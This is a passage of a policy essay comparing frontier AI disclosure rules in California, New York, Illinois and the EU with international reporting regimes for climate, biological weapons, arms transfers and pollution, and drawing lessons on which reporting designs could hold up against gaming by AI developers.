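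New York's rules are still stricter than California's in some ways. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires a framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", and a state office must agree to any schedule for internal-risk summaries other than every three months. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and three contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

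Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 and added annual outside audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. This suggests that a developer can use one document for several jurisdictions when their requirements are nearly the same.

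### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws but makes less of the safety information public. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models and adopt a copyright policy. They must also use a European Commission template to publish a summary of their training data, listing the main data collections and the websites from which they took the most material. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce.

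Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes what developers disclose and to whom. Developers of systemic-risk models give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model. They supply technical documentation to the AI Office on request and to downstream companies within 14 days of a request, and they keep old versions for ten years. Under the Code, signatories need to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

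| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 1e26 FLOP | Above 1e26 FLOP | General-purpose models; extra duties, as a rule, above 1e25 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
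| Model report | Public, by release | Public, by release | AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Training-data summary | Under a separate law, AB 2013 | Not required | Public |
| Technical documentation | Not required | Not required | AI Office and downstream companies |
| Summary of internal-use risk | State office, normally every three months | State office, normally every three months | No separate summary |
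| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In the two states, these fines apply only to large frontier developers. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to about $600 million in the EU for a violation that might cost it $1 million in California.

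### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest thing to an international developer report is a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD launched this reporting framework in February 2025. It is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed in 2023 under its Hiroshima Process. An organisation from any country can answer the questions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

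The questionnaire's seven parts cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. Typical questions are how the organisation defines and classifies risks and whether outsiders test its systems, and most of the answers are in prose.

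The first twenty reports appeared in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with several Japanese telecoms and electronics companies and some much smaller firms, but no Chinese developer did. Replying is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The questions concern the organisation as a whole, so a company can answer all of them without giving a test result for any model. The framework has at least shown that developers in several countries will publicly answer the same questions. An agency would need to add questions about individual models and have its members make answering compulsory by law.

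### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the longest series of measurements. Its researchers, most of them at American universities, score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power used in a model's final training run. Companies can see their scores and respond before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

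| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports; researchers' searches for six companies | 41 | 95 |

The averages exaggerate the changes. Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies filled in reports for the index, each disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored below the others' usual level. Companies the team had scored before also lost points, with Mistral falling by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Harder questions explain some of these losses, but not all. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, disclosed its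 training compute in 2024 (6e23 FLOP) but withheld it in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects that use has. They were more willing to publish test results, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory.

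IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. The index measures openness, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe or near the frontier. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that effort explains part of the difference. The 2025 edition appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline for the new laws than as a test of them.

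Zhu's study comes closest to a test of compliance. Zhu compared each commitment across successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision would tell a reader that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight revisions by six developers came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, and for 252 of them (64%) the account would not have told a reader both things. If an account gets credit for at least naming the kind of commitment affected, the share falls to 30%.

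Google DeepMind, for example, set a danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024 rates. A later version referred only to acceleration from historical rates, and the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70% of weakenings unreported, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

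These percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, although Anthropic is one of the developers studied, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample, and their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change fell below the usual standard. Their coding still gave strict shares of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample, so the broad finding doesn't depend on fine judgements.

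Both California and the EU now require an explanation when a framework changes. The strict share was 60% in the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. These are too few revisions to show any effect of the law, but they show no sign of improvement. xAI published no account of a revision between December 2025 and June 2026 in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. It is uncertain whether that breached SB 53, because the act requires a justification for a "material modification" but doesn't define the term.

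### Putting the laws into practice

A regulator has to settle many such questions before a disclosure law works. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify several choices that California still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect early answers to shape the state's approach for years.

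California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but in February the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In the meantime, developers had to use the contact details on the office's website.

There could also be more reports than staff can read. Only a handful of models exceeded 1e26 FLOP in mid-2026, but Mondaq's article on Illinois cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Raising the compute threshold would limit the workload, but models just below it will become more capable as training becomes more efficient.

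The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the same approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The statute supports ARI's reading better. Officials receive summaries and review incident reports, but the publication rules give them no right to inspect a model or repeat a test. The Carnegie guide itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

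### Evidence or publicity

The argument for requiring disclosure first and detailed safety rules later comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and the science of testing models is immature, so a legislature that writes detailed safety rules now may get them wrong, and early choices are hard to reverse. If it waits, it may know little more in three years, because much of the evidence stays inside the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. A disclosure law is supposed to ease it by letting developers choose their methods while creating a public record of what they tried.

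Suppose four developers each publish their test for hacking ability, and over the next two years, models that two of the tests rated harmless break into real computer systems. Legislators would then have grounds to reject those two tests and require something closer to the others. If the developers had not published their tests, legislators would know about the break-ins but not about the tests that failed to predict them.

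This reasoning is sound, but its supporters are a fairly small group. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and helps run the transparency index, while Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and Carnegie's guide. These works develop one position and do not independently confirm it. They also do not show that any legislature has used disclosed evidence in this way. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California unveiled recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, but the real break-ins earlier that year may have influenced the recommendations as much as anything developers had published.

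Critics reply that such evidence is hard to use when each developer chooses what to report. One company might report how its model performs on biology questions with safeguards on, while another might report a different test with safeguards off. Nobody could tell from the two reports which model was more dangerous. SB 53 permits this because it specifies the subjects a report must cover but lets the developer decide which tests to run and how much to say about them.

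Outsiders can make some developers' documents easier to compare by scoring them against a common list of criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this and argues that detailed scores show each company which criteria it has failed to meet. Such scoring works for policies, which anyone can read, but it can't make two different biology tests comparable. A regulator can go further and set minimum content. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the state's AI office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. However, officials could set a standard just before researchers find a better method, a danger the California report's approach was meant to avoid.

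A second criticism is that developers use these documents as publicity. Zhu's finding that developers announce improvements more readily than retreats fits this view, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index, which also fits. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

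SB 53 could even encourage vague commitments. The statute requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a developer that doesn't risks a fine of up to $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Because developers write the frameworks themselves, they are safest making commitments that nobody can prove they broke. Zhu's figures do not show this happening so far. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in later ones.

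Defenders point out that both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody checks, but argues that its incentive to do so is weak. Regulators can return to the published documents if the developer's claims later prove wrong. I expect this written record to deter outright lies better than omissions. The laws also excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

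The incentives are worse for training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if obeying it would expose them to a larger penalty under copyright or privacy law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, with a civil penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. By comparison, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books. A developer in a similar position would save money by not disclosing and paying the fine, unless the fine were much larger.

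### What an agency could standardise

A good starting point for an agency would be facts that mean the same thing in every country. California and New York already require the same basic entries for each model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. An international form could add a version number, so that a reader can tell which model a test result describes. None of this would burden developers much.

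Developers could also be required to disclose training compute. They already have to calculate it to know whether they have crossed a legal threshold, and the agency could set one counting rule that includes fine-tuning and other later training. Companies guard the exact figure, as the transparency index shows, so they might report it only to the agency and publish a range, such as 1e26 to 3e26 FLOP.

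A standard format for test results is needed more than standard tests, because models improve quickly enough to make a good test useless within a year or two, and a treaty body would struggle to replace it in time. The body could instead specify what developers record about any test: the model version, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, who ran the test and whether the questions had appeared in the training data. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call have already promised to publish non-sensitive results in a common format.

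For safety frameworks, the agency could adopt Zhu's proposal that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Developers should also keep old versions online. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, which left readers with a list of changes they could not check.

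Summaries of internal risk would be the most valuable addition and the hardest to share, because they describe a company's best unreleased models. The agency could set the questions and a three-month schedule, while national regulators kept the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers publish versions of the confidential summaries with the sensitive parts removed, so that they don't have to write a second report. It also supports templates that aren't too prescriptive.

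States look much less likely to agree on training data disclosure, because copyright law differs between countries and an honest answer can be expensive. The EU's template could serve as an optional annex. States will also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a reporting form can't settle that. The form could, however, require each developer to state its danger thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to apply them. That requirement would have kept the "2x" in Google DeepMind's framework or at least made its removal obvious.

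## How public reporting works in other fields

An agency with a well-designed reporting form for AI would still need governments to send reports and readers who could act on them. Governments already report to one another on greenhouse gases, biological laboratories and arms sales, and the records show which governments report and when. There is less evidence that these reports change what governments do. Economists have tested the effects of publication mainly on factories, water suppliers and hospitals, where a rule starts on a known date and outcomes can be counted afterwards.

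### Climate reports under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, so other governments depend on its reports to know whether it is meeting that target. Members send a biennial transparency report to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty. Under UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), each report must contain a national inventory of emissions and enough information to track progress towards the target. Developed countries must also list the support they have given to poorer ones. Countries enter much of this information in common tables, and the secretariat posts the reports on its website.

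A government that doesn't report a figure for a line of its greenhouse gas inventory enters a code giving the reason. The activity may not occur there, nobody may have estimated the emissions, the figure may be included in another line, or it may be confidential. A reader who sees the code for "confidential" at least learns that the government is withholding a figure. AI reports could use similar codes, because a reader of a system card usually can't tell whether the developer skipped a test or ran it and withheld the result.

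The rules are less demanding for poorer countries. The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to report. Other developing countries can claim flexibility on particular points, such as leaving out projections of future emissions. A government that does so has to name the provision, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will meet the full requirement, but reviewers are not allowed to question its decision. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, found that seventeen developing countries had used the flexibility on projections, and several promised to include projections in their next report.

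A team of experts checks each country's climate report against the rules, either remotely or, with the government's consent, in the country itself. The team may not make political judgements or say whether a country's target is adequate. Other governments can then ask questions. In June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports and received 148 questions from 25 parties, an average of only four per country, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half the questions were about climate targets and the policies for meeting them.

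The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and Moosmann counted 86 submitted by then. The countries listed in Annex I of the parent treaty, mostly developed ones, have reported on their emissions for decades.

| Group | Members | Reported on time |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I countries | 43 | 33 (77%) |
| Other countries that had to report | 77 | 40 (52%) |
| Least developed countries and small island states | 75 | 13 (17%) |

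Many of the missing reports came later. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) counted 105 by the end of February 2025, and the 90 countries that had yet to report were all outside Annex I. By October 2026 the total had reached 137, covering some 85% of global emissions (WAM, 2026, *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches*). A draft decision for the COP31 climate conference put it at 140 in mid-November (UNFCCC, 2026, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*). The conference could not agree on the decision (Stiell, 2026, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*), but that doesn't affect the count.

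Reviewers took time to catch up, and by the end of September 2025 they had completed 40 reviews and published only 11, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The November draft lists 112 reviews and 80 countries that had faced questions from other governments. The next deadline is 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, so up to 60 governments will be writing a second report before anyone has questioned them about the first. The United States won't be among them because it has left the agreement for a second time, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), and no longer has a duty to report.

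Shortages of staff and money explain part of the lateness. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 governments said they relied on a few trained people and could lose much of their office's knowledge if those people left. Many also depended heavily on foreign consultants, struggled with software in English or waited a long time for grants. One group of countries complained that the reporting tools suited large emitters and created needless work for small islands. These governments were also asking for more money, so they had a reason to stress their difficulties, but the pattern in the table fits what they said. Poverty can't explain why ten Annex I countries missed the deadline. Moosmann mentions slow official approval and late changes to the reporting software as possible causes but doesn't test either.

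### Biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and an attempt to negotiate a verification protocol failed in 2001. Since 1987, its members have exchanged annual forms called confidence-building measures. The forms are due by 15 April and cover each country's high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The commitment to submit them is political, and there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. A government with nothing new to declare can tick a box to say so.

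Nobody reviews the confidence-building measure (CBM) forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's web page, *CBM Report Submissions*, lists the states that have reported, but the public can read a state's forms only if that state consents.

Participation has nevertheless grown. CBW Events (2025), a website that follows the treaty's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023, the first year above 100, then 113 in 2024 and 101 by August 2025. The treaty has almost 190 members, so about 60% reported in 2024. CBW Events also reported that Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in August 2025 that much of the good news came from states reporting for the first time. According to a United Nations transcript, the unit opened an electronic platform in 2018. This may have helped, but numbers had already been rising for some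 years.

More returns do not necessarily mean more knowledge. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues described doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, and found that hardly anyone analyses them. The forms have not changed since 2011, the year before researchers first presented CRISPR as a tool for editing genes. CBW Events suggests that some governments may not report because they can't see what reporting achieves.

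The early history gives them some reason for doubt. The Soviet Union filed forms in the late 1980s while running the largest biological weapons programme ever built. Russia admitted to an offensive programme in its 1992 form, after defectors had already described it to Western intelligence services. A reviewer with no right to visit laboratories might also have missed the lie, but other members had no procedure even for asking about gaps in the forms.

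### The UN arms register

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after the Gulf War. Iraq had bought a huge arsenal from many suppliers, and nobody had added up the sales. The UN asks every government to report by 31 May each year how many tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles it exported and imported in the previous year. Reporting is voluntary, and the UN publishes the returns without reviewing them. A government that traded none of these can send a nil return, which takes a few minutes.

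The buyer and seller in an arms transfer both report it, so anyone can compare their entries. If an exporter lists forty tanks and the importer lists none, one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something. The cause is often mundane, such as two ministries counting a delivery from different dates. The comparison needs no inspectors, and an exporter's report can reveal a purchase by a government that sent none.

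In most years of the 1990s, fewer than 100 governments reported to the register. The number rose to a peak of 126 for the year 2001, helped by regional workshops that the UN and a few donor governments held for officials. Many of the new reports were nil returns, meaning the government had nothing to report. Once the workshops became rare, many of these governments stopped reporting. By the mid-2010s the register received about half as many reports as at its peak, and the number has not recovered. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires an annual report on similar weapons. Its members can send the same figures to both, but for a small ministry the voluntary report is the obvious one to drop.

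Some governments also had political reasons not to report. Several Arab states objected that the register left out nuclear weapons, and so Israel's most important weapons. African governments were more worried about rifles and machine guns, which none of the original categories covered. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007.

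The number of returns fell more sharply than the amount of information they provided. A few countries export most of the world's major weapons, and most of them kept reporting while states with nothing to declare stopped.

### What gets states to report

| | Paris Agreement | Biological forms | Arms register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legal, except for the poorest states and small islands | Political commitment | Voluntary |
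| Deadline | 31 December, every two years | 15 April, yearly | 31 May, yearly |
| Review | Experts, then questions from other states | None | None, but buyers' and sellers' entries can be compared |
| Public | Yes | If the state consents | Yes |
| Participation | 86 on time, 140 by November 2026 | 113 in 2024 | 126 at its peak, for 2001; about half that since the mid-2010s |

The legal duty had less effect than one might expect. Of the 120 countries that had to send a climate report, 61% met the deadline, which is about the same as the share of members that sent biological forms in 2024 without any legal duty. The comparison is rough, because a climate report takes a team of specialists many months, while a biological form may only require ticking a box. It still suggests that the effort required matters a great deal. Simple templates, training and a short "nothing to report" form bring in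 more returns, but most of the extra ones come from states with little to report.

Reciprocity matters more to states that have something to hide. China's protest over Taiwan shows that a government will withdraw its own report if it dislikes another's. An AI register would probably run into the same dispute, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips and Taiwan is not a UN member. Negotiators would have to decide who reports that output before they could count anything else. Companies could report to the agency under a technical arrangement that avoids the question of statehood, as Taiwan's nuclear plants have long done with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

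Review probably does more to improve the quality of reports than to increase their number. Many governments told the UNFCCC that reviewers' findings helped them identify gaps. Many also said that preparing a report improved coordination between their ministries, so a government may benefit from reporting even if nobody abroad reads what it writes. This is an argument for an AI agency to pay for training officials in small states, but a weak argument for judging the agency by how many reports it receives. Honest reports from the United States and China, which host most of the world's large AI clusters, would be more useful than a hundred reports from other states with nothing to declare.

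### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives the best-known account of why some disclosure rules work, based on a study of eighteen policies, most of them American. It calls these rules "targeted transparency" because each one makes particular organisations publish particular facts to reduce a particular harm. A rule succeeds only if people receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it and choose differently because of it, and the organisation then notices the change and improves in response.

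From 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A customer who sees a "C" in the window needs no training to understand it and can eat elsewhere. Losing customers gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. By contrast, the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 gave people nothing to act on, since commuters still had to go to work when the threat level rose from yellow to orange.

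The restaurant evidence later turned out to be weaker than it looked. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie had estimated in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties without new grades showed the same drop. Fung, Graham and Weil may still be right about what disclosure needs in order to work, but meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee that it will. Their account is also easy to apply after the fact, because whenever a policy fails, one can find some step that went wrong.

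### Factories and water suppliers

The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most famous disclosure policy. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants with at least ten employees had to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released. They had to report a chemical only if they made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. They could estimate the amounts released.

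The first figures, published in June 1989, surprised investors. James Hamilton examined 436 listed companies in *Pollution as News* (1995) and found that those in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This fits the theory, with shareholders in place of the restaurant's customers. However, these companies may also have cut more because they still had the cheapest cuts to make.

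Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, and supporters credited the inventory. Its effect is hard to isolate because the rule applied to the whole country at once, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison, and because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the reported fall also came from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 26,000 to 24,000 pounds can drop out of the inventory, so its reported releases fall to zero even if it still emits nearly as much. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

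*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared plants' emissions reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that plants reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the plants' figures also differed from what real measurements normally produce, which suggests that some plants were guessing or deliberately misreporting. Monitors are few and pick up pollution from other sources, so the comparison can't prove that any particular plant misreported. Emissions probably fell, for several reasons, but by less than the official total implied.

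Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report that lists any violations of safety standards. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people must mail it to every household, while smaller ones may be able to publish it in a newspaper. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailed reports cut total violations by 30–44% and the more severe health violations by 40–57%.

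These households could not change their water supplier, but they could complain to local officials, and managers may have cleaned up in advance to avoid a letter to every voter in town. The study covers one state, and large suppliers could have improved for reasons that did not affect small ones. It also counts recorded violations, which suppliers can influence. *Sampling Out*, a 2009 paper by Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe, found signs that some suppliers took extra samples to avoid breaking a rule on bacteria. Under that rule, no more than 5% of a large supplier's monthly samples could test positive. Three positives in 40 samples (7.5%) would break the rule, but 20 more clean samples would bring the share down to exactly 5% without making the water safer.

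### Surgeons and oil revenues

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen from 4.17% to 2.45% in three years. The fall may show that disclosure worked, but a surgeon could also improve the published rate by turning away patients who looked likely to die, because no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon can see.

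David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly Americans in Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994, and compared the two states with the rest of the country before and after publication began. They followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had surgery. If surgeons had only become better, these patients as a whole should have done better too. Instead, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose and sicker patients had worse outcomes. They concluded that the report cards had done harm overall, at least in the short run.

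Their data end only a few years after publication began, so surgeons and statisticians may have adapted later. The report cards also helped some patients find hospitals suited to their needs. But a survey of Pennsylvania's heart specialists by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein supports the main finding. When asked about the report cards, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Yet in a later survey by the same researchers, only 12% of bypass patients had known about the report cards before surgery.

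The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative is closer to what an AI agency might run, because it places duties on both companies and governments. It began in 2002 in response to corruption in countries rich in oil, gas and minerals, and more than 50 countries now take part. Companies disclose what they pay a government, the government discloses what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the two. A group of officials, companies and civil society organisations oversees the work in each country. A gap between the figures can reveal theft or bad bookkeeping.

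Evaluations have found that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative has had little effect on the corruption and poverty that led to its creation. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool et al., 2016) examined the first sixteen countries to meet the initiative's standard. On most measures of governance and development, they did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis et al., 2017) was more positive, finding that membership offered some protection against the rise in corruption that often accompanies mining. However, governments choose whether to join, and a reforming government might have reduced corruption anyway. A 2017 review, *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative Been a Success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala), concluded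 that the initiative had done best at establishing itself and spreading a norm of openness, but found only thin evidence of wider benefits to society.

One likely reason is that matching payments to receipts doesn't show how the money is then spent. A minister can record every dollar of oil revenue correctly and then award a road contract to a cousin. Citizens who find out may have no free press or fair elections through which to object.

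### Who would use reports on AI

A business choosing an AI model is in much the same position as someone choosing where to eat lunch. It can compare prices, error rates and data protection, and buy from another developer. But the reports that California and New York require mainly concern catastrophic risk, and most of that harm would fall on people other than the customer. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a chatbot gets drug doses right. But if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, the hospital suffers no more than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model from a safer developer.

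The neighbours of a chemical plant are a better comparison, because they face a risk from a product they may never buy. Investors applied some of the pressure on chemical companies, but this is less likely to work for AI. A privately held developer has no daily share price that could fall, and one alarming system card would hardly affect the value of a company with as many businesses as Alphabet. Insurers might do more if courts made developers pay for the damage their models cause and there were enough incidents to calculate premiums.

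Other readers can act more directly. A regulator can open an investigation when a report contradicts an earlier one. A government that buys AI services can refuse to sign a contract until the developer fills the gaps in its report. The developer's own employees may be the most useful readers, because they can recognise a false statement that would fool an outsider and can cite a published commitment when they complain. Ordinary citizens have the weakest position. They can write to their representatives, as water customers could, but elected officials don't run frontier developers the way they often run a town's water supply.

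It also matters whether the thing disclosed can be measured. Laboratories know how to count bacteria in water. For AI, an agency could count training compute, security breaches and days of outside testing in much the same way everywhere. But none of these measures danger directly. The toxics inventory has the same problem, since a pound of one chemical may be far more poisonous than a pound of another. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what readers want to know, but they still can't compare results between developers.

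Measuring the effect of the disclosure laws will also be difficult. Bennear and Olmstead could compare 517 suppliers on both sides of a clear threshold. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them must obey the same few laws, so a statistical comparison would show very little. Researchers will mostly have to trace individual cases, for instance by asking whether a developer delayed a release after critics noticed a missing test. An agency could help by recording when each state's rules take effect.

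### The failures to expect

Box-ticking is the most likely failure at first, because current laws let developers give vague answers and few readers can punish them for it. Biological reporting forms have survived for decades under similar conditions. Zhu's study suggests that a company can also revise its framework on schedule and still leave readers badly informed. Reviewers could reduce the problem without judging whether a developer is safe. Climate reviewers can't make that kind of judgment either, but they check that each required item is present and follows the agreed method.

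Companies are more likely to game a reporting system once the results have consequences. Some chemical plants avoided a reporting duty by staying just under its threshold, and AI developers could do the same, which might mean keeping a training run slightly below 1e26 FLOP. The laws could reduce this by requiring a developer to keep reporting for, say, two years after it last crossed the threshold.

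Repeated testing is harder to detect. Suppose a test of hacking ability is noisy, and a model crosses the developer's danger threshold in 30% of runs. A developer that runs the test once has a 30% chance of a worrying result. One that runs it five times and publishes only the most reassuring result has to report a worrying one only if all five runs cross the threshold, and the chance of that is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002, or about one in 400.

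If the developer had to publish all five results, the chance that readers saw at least one worrying result would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. What it published would be genuine in both cases, so a reporting form should ask for the number of runs and the results of all of them.

The surgeons' behaviour suggests that a developer that must publish what it finds may prefer not to look, especially for abilities that no law names and no rival tests for. That would be worse than selective publication. Dranove and colleagues detected the avoidance of sick patients because their data included people who never had surgery. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a list of planned tests that each developer files with the agency or its regulator before testing begins, so that an official could see which tests were dropped. Developers would need to be free to add tests later, since they often discover new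 risks during testing, but they would have to explain any they left out.

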